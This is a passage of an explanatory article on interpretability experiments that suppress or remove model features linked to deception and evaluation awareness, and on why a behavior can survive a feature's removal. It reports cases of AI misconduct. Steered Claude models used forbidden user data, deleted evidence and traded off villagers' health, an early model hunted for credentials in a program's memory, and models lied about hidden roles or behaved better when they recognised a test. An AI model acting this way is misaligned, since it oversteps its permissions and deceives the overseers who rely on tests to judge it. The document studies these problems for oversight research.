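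The comparison may not hold. A multilingual model often has to read one language and answer in another, so training favors keeping comprehension and production separate. It's not obvious that training also favors separating the decision to lie from the wording of the lie. A deception feature in an early or middle layer could also be part of the decision itself, in which case removing it would change more than the wording.

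An experiment could settle this for a given feature. A researcher would start with prompts on which the model lies, set the active deception features to zero, and keep the cases where the false statement disappears. They would then measure the model's inclination to mislead without relying on that statement, as the comprehension tests did for French. For example, in a game with hidden roles, the model could choose its next move from lettered options, some of which make sense only for a player who wants to mislead the others. If the model stopped falsely claiming to be a Liberal but kept choosing those moves, removing the features would have changed only what it said.

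The researcher could also train a classifier on the unedited model's activations to distinguish a player who lies about its role from one who says the same words honestly. After removing the feature, the researcher would apply the classifier to layers after the edited one, because at the edited layer it might only detect that the feature is missing. Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku included a similar check.

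If the classifier still detected the lying role, that alone wouldn't show that the model was using the information, because the prompt states the role and the model may only be retaining it. The researcher would have to change the activity that the classifier reads and see whether the misleading moves stop. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes a complementary approach to unlearned models by testing whether missing features can be restored in the model's activity without retraining. The best evidence that removing a deception feature had a deep effect would be that misleading moves became as rare as they are for an honest player, while removing equally active but unrelated features left them as common as before.

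## Claude Sonnet 4.5: suppressing the features that recognize a test

A model may behave well in a safety test partly because it recognizes the test. If so, it could behave worse in ordinary use than in the test. In September 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to find out how much of the model's good behavior depended on recognizing tests. Its researchers suppressed features that might help the model do so, then ran safety tests again. Claude became less likely to say that it was being tested and, in some scenarios, more likely to misbehave.

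Anthropic describes the experiments in the model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release. Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had audited a frontier model's internals before releasing it.

### Features that grew during training

When Claude says it is being tested, it rarely does anything harmful in that test. Anthropic calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." Researchers could ignore the runs in which the model mentions a test, but a model could recognize a test without saying so. The researchers therefore looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

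They compared two snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. One came from early in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and the other was the finished model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then ran both snapshots on several sets of test scenarios, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and looked for the features that had increased most. Four of these seemed relevant:

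- "Fake or suspicious content" is active on false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely.
- "Fictional content and entities" makes the word "fictional" more likely.
- "Machine-generated text" is active on boilerplate and nonsense.
- "Rationalism and AI safety" is active on discussions of AI safety and on text about LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss it.

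One set of scenarios consisted of honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. The "fake or suspicious content" feature's activation increased more on these than any other feature's. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the feature wasn't responding to the model saying that the situation looked fake. On ordinary documents, feature activations barely changed between the snapshots.

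This is suggestive, but training also changed many other things. The ten features that grew most on the honeypots also include one for cautious refusals, one for harmful "how to" requests and one for JavaScript code. Also, none of the four labels refers to a test. A model could represent a series of emails as contrived without representing that it is being tested.

### How the researchers suppressed them

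The researchers chose 14 directions. Ten were SAE features: the four above and six they found in other ways, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The labels of these six include "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

The researchers computed the other four directions, called contrastive vectors, without an SAE. For each one, they subtracted the model's activity at the end of one short prompt from its activity at the end of another. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

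They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. Like the negative steering in earlier experiments, this isn't the same as removing a feature. But the four features that had grown were active on the test prompts, unlike most of the deception features in Gemma 2.

Anthropic set the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not noticeably damage the model, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers. For the SAE features, the edit was a fixed multiple of the average activity size at that layer. Anthropic doesn't publish the multiple or any exam scores for the steered model, so outsiders can't tell how close the settings were to damaging it. Anthropic writes that better methods of setting the strength and measuring damage would increase confidence in such experiments.

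As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, with edits the same size as those for the chosen features. The contrastive vectors kept their own lengths, which differed, so the control doesn't match them in size.

### Fewer mentions of a test and some misbehavior

The researchers used three sets of scenarios in which the model could take a clearly harmful action, such as deleting evidence.

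| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced how often Claude mentioned a test. The effect on misbehavior was less consistent. Suppressing the most effective directions led to misbehavior on 8 or 9 percent of the prompts, while suppressing most directions led to it on 1 to 5 percent or none.

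Suppressing the random features reduced mentions of a test less and never led to misbehavior. If the researchers tried each one on all 100 prompts, they saw no harmful action in 1,000 runs, so the largest effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. A direction that produced only one harmful action is harder to distinguish from noise.

Some of Claude's good behavior therefore probably depended on recognizing a test. But even with the most effective single direction suppressed, Claude behaved well on more than 90 of the 100 honeypots. Suppressing several directions at once might have had a larger effect.

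Claude mentioned a test in every one of the research sabotage scenarios, so suppression should have had a large effect there if Claude's good behavior depended mainly on recognizing a test. Suppression led to only one or a few harmful actions in 50 runs, although it may have left much of Claude's awareness of being tested in place. Anthropic takes this small effect, and the lack of any effect on financial crimes, as signs that the model is fairly well aligned.

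The honeypots also closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training. Claude may have learned to behave well in such scenarios without becoming equally reliable elsewhere, and suppressing awareness of a test would not reveal that.

Suppression affected the early snapshot more than the finished model. Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped the snapshot from mentioning tests at all, and its rate of misbehavior rose more, in some cases above that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training made the model behave better partly by increasing its awareness of tests and partly in ways that don't depend on that awareness.

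### An AI investigator and longer conversations

In another experiment, a second AI model acted as an investigator, setting up scenarios and talking to Claude over many turns. The researchers used 50 sets of instructions for the investigator. They also used weaker steering than before, because the original strength degraded Claude in long conversations.

Suppressing several of the directions again reduced mentions of a test and increased concerning behavior. "Fake or suspicious content" and the fictional-versus-real vector stood out because suppressing each increased several kinds of bad behavior. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of suppressing random features.

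In one scenario, Claude was training a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Normally it left the data out and explained why. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy to improve performance. In another scenario, Claude ran a mining operation that was poisoning the water of nearby villages. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept prioritizing production and called the villagers' health a "manageable trade-off".

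In both cases, Claude went along with the scenario's incentives. Anthropic reports that this was the general pattern and that Claude did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### Do the features matter without steering?

To estimate how much the features affect behavior at their normal values, the researchers collected 1,000 unsteered answers to the honeypots, ten for each prompt. They used the early snapshot because the finished model mentioned a test so often that too few answers that didn't were left for comparison.

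The researchers then checked whether the activations of the four features that had grown could predict the model's behavior. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted good or bad behavior slightly better than chance. The prediction was even weaker when the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything.

Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero share of the variation between runs. This is a correlation in an unfinished model, but it makes the steering results more credible because it doesn't depend on artificially changing the features' activity. It also suggests that the features play a minor role at their normal strengths.

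### What the change in behavior means

The most worrying interpretation is that suppression shows how Claude behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. This seems to be supported by an example in which Claude played a company's AI assistant that had been secretly sharing the company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, Claude refused to delete it and did not mention a test. When the researchers used a vector to steer it away from the idea of being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. If the vector represents what its name suggests, the original refusal may have depended partly on an unspoken awareness of being tested.

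However, Claude deleted the files without any written reasoning, which Anthropic says is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. The comparison with random features makes general damage less likely to explain the overall results, although features active on the same prompts would have been a stronger control. The user-data example also doesn't look like confusion, because Claude correctly explained which rule it was breaking.

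Another possibility is that some of the features help Claude notice wrongdoing, whether or not it is in a test. This is a particular concern for "Fake or suspicious content", which makes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Suppressing this feature might make the model slower to notice that an instruction is dishonest. Anthropic considers a similar objection, that its directions might mix awareness of tests with ethical behavior, but thinks this is unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't refer to good or bad behavior and the features don't seem to represent ethics. This is a good answer for the fictional-versus-real vector, which also increased several kinds of misbehavior, but a weaker one for a feature connected with fraud.

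Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind Claude of its ethical principles. It stresses that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results. It also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, though it calls that evidence far from airtight. Claude's misbehavior fits Anthropic's explanation, since Claude mostly went along with harmful instructions and incentives. A model that had been hiding its own goals might have started to pursue them once it stopped suspecting a test.

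If, as Anthropic suggests, Claude needs a test to remind it of its principles, it will lack that reminder in ordinary use, and tests will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it does not know the mechanism. Researchers could check the explanation by suppressing the features and adding a reminder of the principles to the prompt. If the misbehavior disappeared, that would support the explanation.

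Researchers would learn more about Claude's behavior in ordinary use by setting the features to their average values in real conversations, a form of mean ablation. Negative steering may push the features well below those values, making Claude less likely to treat a conversation as a test than it ever is in practice.

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua summarizes the Claude results much as Anthropic does, saying that suppression "would sometimes increase" misbehavior. Hua's own project instead uses models that researchers have trained to act differently when someone is evaluating them. Researchers know how such a model behaves outside a test, so they can check whether suppression brings that behavior out, which nobody can yet do for Claude.

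### Weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, describes how Anthropic tried to fix the problem during training. It removed training material that it suspected of making the model more aware of tests, including anything resembling the honeypots. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

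The researchers again suppressed contrastive vectors and SAE features, this time at a published strength of 0.25 times the average activation size at the middle layer, roughly the most they could use without noticeable damage. In conversations with an AI investigator, suppression usually reduced mentions of a test and modestly increased misbehavior. But random features had similar but weaker effects, so Anthropic concludes that some of the change came from steering itself.

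Suppression had little or no effect in other tests. It did not change the results in scenarios about sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Some directions slightly increased blackmail, while random features did not. Several directions made Opus 4.5 less firm with users who were convinced of something impossible, or less likely to reveal that a developer had told it to mislead the user. But in these last two tests, some directions improved its behavior, and random ones sometimes had effects of a similar size.

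Anthropic infers that awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.5's behavior less than Sonnet 4.5's. This may be right, but the two experiments used different directions and somewhat different tests. The directions for Opus 4.5 might also have captured its awareness less well.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported the same kinds of tests, again finding mainly a modest increase in some forms of misbehavior. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested isn't distorting the results much, but suggests this may change. He predicts that future models will recognize tests more reliably and mention them less, partly because it will seem too obvious to mention. If he is right, counting how often a model mentions being tested will become a poor way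 to check whether suppression has worked.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported an experiment on an early version of that model. It used three contrastive vectors and no SAE features. The vectors were for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers suppressed each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of the activity at the middle layer. This strength is lower than the one for Opus 4.5, but the two aren't directly comparable because edits at many layers can add up.

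The controls were better matched than before, because the researchers made them in the same way as the other vectors, but from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the three test-related vectors moderately increased misbehavior, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less overall than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

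The same card describes an experiment on a feature for bad behavior, labeled "unsafe and risky code". A user had asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and searched for them, eventually in the memory of a running program. The researchers replayed the session while steering the feature in both directions.

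Turning the feature down reduced the search for credentials, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the search, because the model more often judged the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. The model might consider the action when the signal is weak and refuse when it is strong.

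This result comes from a single session, but it shows why steering a feature in only one direction can mislead. A researcher would conclude that the feature prevents the search after only turning it up, or that it causes the search after only turning it down.

### How the results affect releases

Anthropic used the Sonnet 4.5 experiments as supporting evidence about whether its safety tests could be trusted. Its main argument was that under every suppression the researchers tried, the finished model behaved at least about as well as models Anthropic had already released, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

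The researchers suppressed awareness of being tested only in Sonnet 4.5, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison with older models. Anthropic expects other Claude models to be somewhat sensitive to suppression too, so the older models might also have behaved worse under it. But the comparison shows only that Sonnet 4.5 was no worse than its predecessors in these tests, not that it is safe.

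The experiments also affected which tests Anthropic relies on. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says it no longer treats the sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios as its main evidence about harmful actions by AI agents, because they make the model so aware of being tested.

Suppression can also help check whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, which matters because Anthropic decides on safeguards partly from tests for those abilities. When researchers suppressed directions for test awareness and refusal in Opus 4.5, its scores on practical biology questions did not change significantly. Anthropic had previously suppressed a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and recovered answers the model was withholding, so this kind of intervention can work. The Opus 4.5 result is therefore some evidence that the model wasn't withholding answers, at least on those questions.

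According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppressing awareness of tests increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic described the effect as modest overall and released the model without fully resolving the finding. It also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of its safety assessment, and the review noted open questions about these results.

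Making tests more realistic would reduce the need for suppression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, uses contrastive vectors to measure the model's awareness of being tested without steering it. The measurements differed between wholly invented scenarios and real coding sessions, but not detectably between real sessions and scenarios built from them. Sonnet 5 could still tell some of these apart when asked directly, and Anthropic notes that not every high-stakes situation has a real session to build on.

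## Why a behavior can survive the removal of its feature

Llama 3.3 70B kept lying when researchers turned down its deception features one at a time, and Gemma 2 2B still refused most harmful prompts after losing whole groups of features. These failures have several possible causes, which call for different responses. The feature may have been mislabeled, and a different one might still control the behavior. Or many parts of the model may produce the behavior together, so that no single feature controls it.

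Removal can also fail for simpler reasons. The feature may be off during the behavior, as most of the deception features in Gemma 2 were, so removing it changes nothing. The removal method can also be too narrow, as the comparison on sycophancy in Llama 3 8B suggested. Or the edit can come too late. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent, with tools for searching the web, running code and asking the user for help. Adding a direction for autonomy at every token raised the average number of tool calls the model made without asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. Adding it only at the tokens the model was writing had no significant effect. The processing of the prompt had apparently already determined whether the model would ask or act. Much of this model consists of recurrent layers,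 which Llama and Gemma lack, so the timing may differ in those models. But removing a feature only while a model writes its answer could likewise come too late.

### The label is wrong

A feature labeled "deception" may activate only on texts about lying, while the model's own lies depend on features with different labels. Removing the labeled feature would then make the model worse at following a story about a con artist without affecting its own lying.

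Yap's experiment shows that a signal can predict a trait well and still give no control over it. Yap wrote pairs of prompts in which one version should bring out a trait, such as eagerness to use tools or willingness to take risks, and the other should suppress it. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart from the activations of SAE features. The probes for tool use and risk used the same SAE, and each explained about 79 percent of the variance. Yap then turned each probe into a steering direction by adding up the features' directions, with the probe's weight pᵢ for each feature:

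v = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

The tool-use direction raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, most of them web searches. The risk direction only made the model do less, and didn't make it bolder at any strength. In what Yap reports as the direction's best condition, the model used no tools in 70 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent without steering.

The two directions that Yap describes as having opposite causal efficacy are almost perpendicular, and they didn't push the model in opposite directions. One changed what the model did, while the other only suppressed activity. The experiment doesn't directly test whether either direction is necessary for the behavior, because Yap added the directions and never removed them. Yap also measured risk by the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, which can't rise much in a model that has mostly stopped calling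 tools.

Labels can also omit what a component contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John, so a researcher who searched the descriptions for that name would not find the neuron.

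Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing features based on their measured effects. For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers using this method found 110 features that mattered, few of which had labels about harm. Measuring every feature takes many runs, but Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which could let researchers make a first selection with fewer runs. If removing features chosen by their effects stops the model from lying even when the "deception" feature stays in place, then researchers who removed only that feature chose the wrong one because they relied on its label.

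### Several features share the work

When features are redundant, the labeled feature contributes to the behavior, but other features contribute enough to sustain it without that one. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can depend on many neurons that a person could still interpret and list, and a researcher would need that list to remove the fact.

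*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured how much of a behavior one or two neurons can account for. The researchers gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters short statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a twin that differed only in the claim. They looked for the neurons that contributed most to the right verdict, and found one in Llama 3 8B Instruct and a pair in each of the other three models. They then replaced these neurons' values with their values on the twin statement.

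| Model | Neurons changed | Preference for the right verdict, before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 7.78 → 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 → 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 → 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 → 5.03 | 57% |

The preference is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart. It fell by about half in every model but stayed well above zero, so on average the models still favored the right answer. An experimenter who counted only correct answers could have concluded that these neurons hardly mattered.

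Redundancy also makes attribution, the usual shortcut for finding important features, less reliable. The toy model flatters whenever a + b exceeds 1. On a prompt where both features are at 1.5, changing either one slightly has no effect, so the slope is zero and attribution gives both features a score of zero, even though removing both ends the flattery. Real models respond less abruptly, but a feature with a good substitute will still tend to look unimportant.

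Testing every combination of features is impractical, because 100 active features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A compromise is to remove the most influential features and then measure the others again, since a substitute gains influence when the feature it duplicates is removed. Ahmad and colleagues cite a method by Gong and colleagues that finds backup components in this way. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates redundancy. If removing one feature lowers the rate of lying by 2 points, removing another lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 60, each can largely substitute for the other.

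### Later layers make up for the loss

Redundancy means that other parts of the model were already contributing to the behavior before the removal. In self-repair, later parts of the model change what they do in response to the removal, within the same run and without any training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer added to the score of the word the model had originally favored. A later attention layer often supported the word more strongly, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the word's score, lowered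 it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Removing a layer that normally adds 2 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6.

This experiment removed whole layers, each of which does far more than a single SAE feature does, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether removing features has the same effect. In the refusal experiments on Gemma 2 2B, inactive features seemed to become active after others were removed, which is some evidence that it does.

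Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at a smaller unit, the single attention head, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They compare the change in the right word's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that score:

self-repair = (change in score) − (change in direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly. The same head could have almost no self-repair at one token and so much at another that the model did better without the head. An average such as 70 percent is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt.

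Part of the repair isn't a response by any component. Just before the model turns its activity into scores, it divides the activity by a number S proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

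Suppose the right word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2 percent change in size offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this mechanism makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the activity at every token they tested, and substituting the head's output from other text shrank it at 91 percent of them. Removing one feature out of hundreds should matter less than removing a head, but removing a large group could matter more.

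### Whether the model responds at all

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components behind self-repair, which they call counterweights, oppose the signal all the time rather than responding to damage. In their account, removing the signal only lifts this opposition.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually. Their scale λ is 1 when a neuron has its normal value for a statement, −1 when it has its value for the twin statement, and 0 halfway between. If a component switches on only when it detects a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found that it changes roughly in a straight line:

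E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part of that contribution that doesn't depend on the altered neuron, and γ is the strength of the connection, which is negative for a counterweight. With own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the normal model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2.5 after a full swap. The component follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to step in to compensate for the swap.

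Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted contributions at values in between fairly well. This is strong evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. But all of it comes from one kind of question and a single word of the answer. The researchers also looked for components whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity, and other components might behave differently. Changes in the size of the activity explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work, but swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the activity the way deleting a head does.

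The scale also shows what zero ablation does. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives λ = −2, which goes past the twin's value and makes the statement look falser than a false one. Setting it to 0 on the false statement gives λ = 2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to delete. This is less of a problem for SAE features because they are usually off. If a feature is at 3 when a model lies and at 0 when it says the same words honestly, zero ablation gives it its honest value. But if the feature is at 3 in the lie and 2 in the honest version, zero ablation gives λ = −5.

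*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that released opposition is only part of self-repair. The experimenters took Pythia-410M, a small research model, and removed ten of its information-retrieving attention heads one after another. The opposing heads weakened until there was almost no opposition left to release, yet the overall backup response kept growing. When the experimenters blocked only the direct path from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backups did not compensate, so what triggers them must reach them at least partly by another route.

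Something similar to the counterweights also occurs in models from which nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. To test for a causal link, the researchers changed how much of one layer's contribution reached the next. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made the next layer add some of the missing contribution itself, especially early in the network.

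The correction began to weaken once the contribution was more than doubled, which may help explain why amplification and removal have different effects. A researcher can amplify a feature until the next layers can no longer fully correct the change. Removing a feature only takes away its normal contribution, and the next layers may be able to correct a change of that size. Patrawala and colleagues propose the link between correction and extreme steering strengths but did not test it on SAE features. They also suspect that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer deletes those that don't fit. If so, the next layer would delete some SAE features anyway, and ablating one of them would have no effect even if its label were accurate.

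To test for self-repair, a researcher can remove the feature, find the later components that support the behavior more than before, and repeat the removal while holding those components at the outputs they had before the removal. If the behavior weakens much more the second time, those components were compensating for the missing feature. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because the feature may normally act through some of them.

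### Regrowth under further training

A model can also regain a behavior through further training. Kapelko (2025) tested this in *Cyclic Ablation* on DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. Kapelko trained SAEs on the model's activity as it processed 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 features associated with the deceptive statements, then fine-tuned the model on deceptive statements alone. A "deception score" fell sharply after each removal and returned to its earlier level or higher during the fine-tuning. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles.

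The experiment supports only a narrower claim than Kapelko's conclusion that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its other abilities. Training a model on deceptive statements would probably teach it to produce them, whichever features had been removed. The score divides a feature's highest activation on deceptive statements by its average activation on true ones, so it doesn't measure how often the model lies. Perplexity rose mostly during the retraining, so the retraining alone could have caused the damage. Kapelko notes that runs with random features removed would have strengthened the evidence. A run with retraining but no removal would also help.

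This matters to a developer who wants to permanently remove a behavior from a model that others can fine-tune. It isn't relevant to self-repair, which happens without any change to the model's weights.

### The SAE doesn't capture the behavior

When an SAE covers the residual stream and a researcher edits every token, later layers receive only the features, a fixed bias and the reconstruction error. If the behavior survives the removal of every feature that seems relevant, the later layers must be using either the remaining features or the error. If the SAE instead covers a single MLP or attention layer, the behavior may also survive because the computation behind it bypasses that layer.

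Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE's reconstruction error contains far more than the usual statistics suggest. Bushnaq estimates by extrapolation that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model, without its error, typically made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers tend to underrate this damage, Bushnaq adds, because they report it on a linear scale, although a rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90 percent, and increase the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

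Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of the SAE's error, which they call "dark matter", from the model's activity. The error is therefore not just noise, and some of it may consist of ordinary features that the SAE failed to learn. But this finding is about the error in general, and nobody has shown that the behavior in the experiments on lying and flattery depends on it.

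The check by Makelov and colleagues, which keeps the error and replaces everything else with an average, can give a number for this. Let C be the intact model's preference for the right name, B its preference when the activity is just the average over all prompts, and A its preference with the average plus e. Their necessity score is

1 − |A − B| / |C − B|

In GPT-2 Small, C was about 3.3. If B were 0.3 and A were 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, so the error alone would restore a fifth of what the average had removed. The average is taken over prompts of the same kind to keep the grammar and the general situation intact. A version for lying would average over transcripts of the same game, with the model in both honest and dishonest roles. If the model still lied appropriately with only that average and the error, the information behind the lie would have to be in the error.

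### Telling the explanations apart

If a model still lies after a researcher removes an active "deception" feature, the explanations predict different results in four further experiments. "Other features" here means those with the largest measured effect on lying after the removal.

| Explanation | Remove the feature and hold compensating parts at their usual outputs | Keep the feature and remove the other features | Remove the feature and the others | Keep only the average and the error |
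|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | lies continue | lies stop | lies stop | lies stop |
| Redundancy | lies continue | lies continue | lies stop | lies stop |
| Self-repair | lies stop or weaken | lies continue | lies may continue | lies stop |
| Behavior in the error | lies continue | lies continue | lies continue | lies continue |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because several explanations can be true at once. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, part of the surviving preference came from counterweights and part from other sources. A graded measure, such as the probability of the false statement, would show how much each contributes. It would also avoid a problem with long answers, where it no longer makes sense to hold later components at their original outputs once the edited model has written a different word.

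### When a behavior stops for the wrong reason

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature controlled a behavior when the behavior stopped because the intervention damaged the model. In Yap's experiments, 78 percent of the agents' tool calls at baseline asked the user for help. Applying the risk direction reduced these requests, so a researcher who counted only requests would have concluded that the agent had become more independent. But the agent made no more calls of other kinds, and in most tasks it made none. With the autonomy direction at strengths above 5, it never used a tool, so it never asked for help either.

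Ablation can also do damage that is harder to see. Rushing and Nanda warn that it can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. The model was never trained on such states, so its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the activations most, or holding the final normalization divisor at its original value. The first suggestion matters less for SAE features, but the second would be useful whenever a researcher removes many features together.

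An intervention can also leave the model fluent but remove something more general than the target behavior. A model instructed to lie in a game will stop lying if it no longer understands its instructions or can't keep track of the other players. Comparing with the same intervention on random features doesn't rule this out, because most random features have nothing to do with instructions or players. A better comparison uses a second task that needs the same general abilities but not the target behavior, such as an honest role in the same game. If the model plays the honest role as well as before but stops lying in the dishonest one, the removal was specific to lying. The refusal experiment on Gemma 2 9B came close to this design, since each of its two sets of features mainly affected its own kind of refusal.

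### Whether SAE features are the right units

Some researchers conclude from such difficulties that SAEs divide the model into the wrong parts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE features did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it gave SAE research lower priority. In 2026, several researchers went further and argued for going back to neurons.

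Interpretability researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, of Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. The early image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the extension of this result to language models as a working hypothesis.

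*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, examined neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. Most neurons had one main role. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

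The best argument for using neurons in removal experiments is that they are part of the model itself. Together they produce an MLP layer's entire output apart from any fixed bias, so there is no reconstruction error that could carry the behavior. But using neurons doesn't solve the other problems. A single fact can still depend on many neurons, and most of the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues followed closely are neurons. MLP neurons also exclude the attention heads, which seem to matter a great deal for sycophancy.

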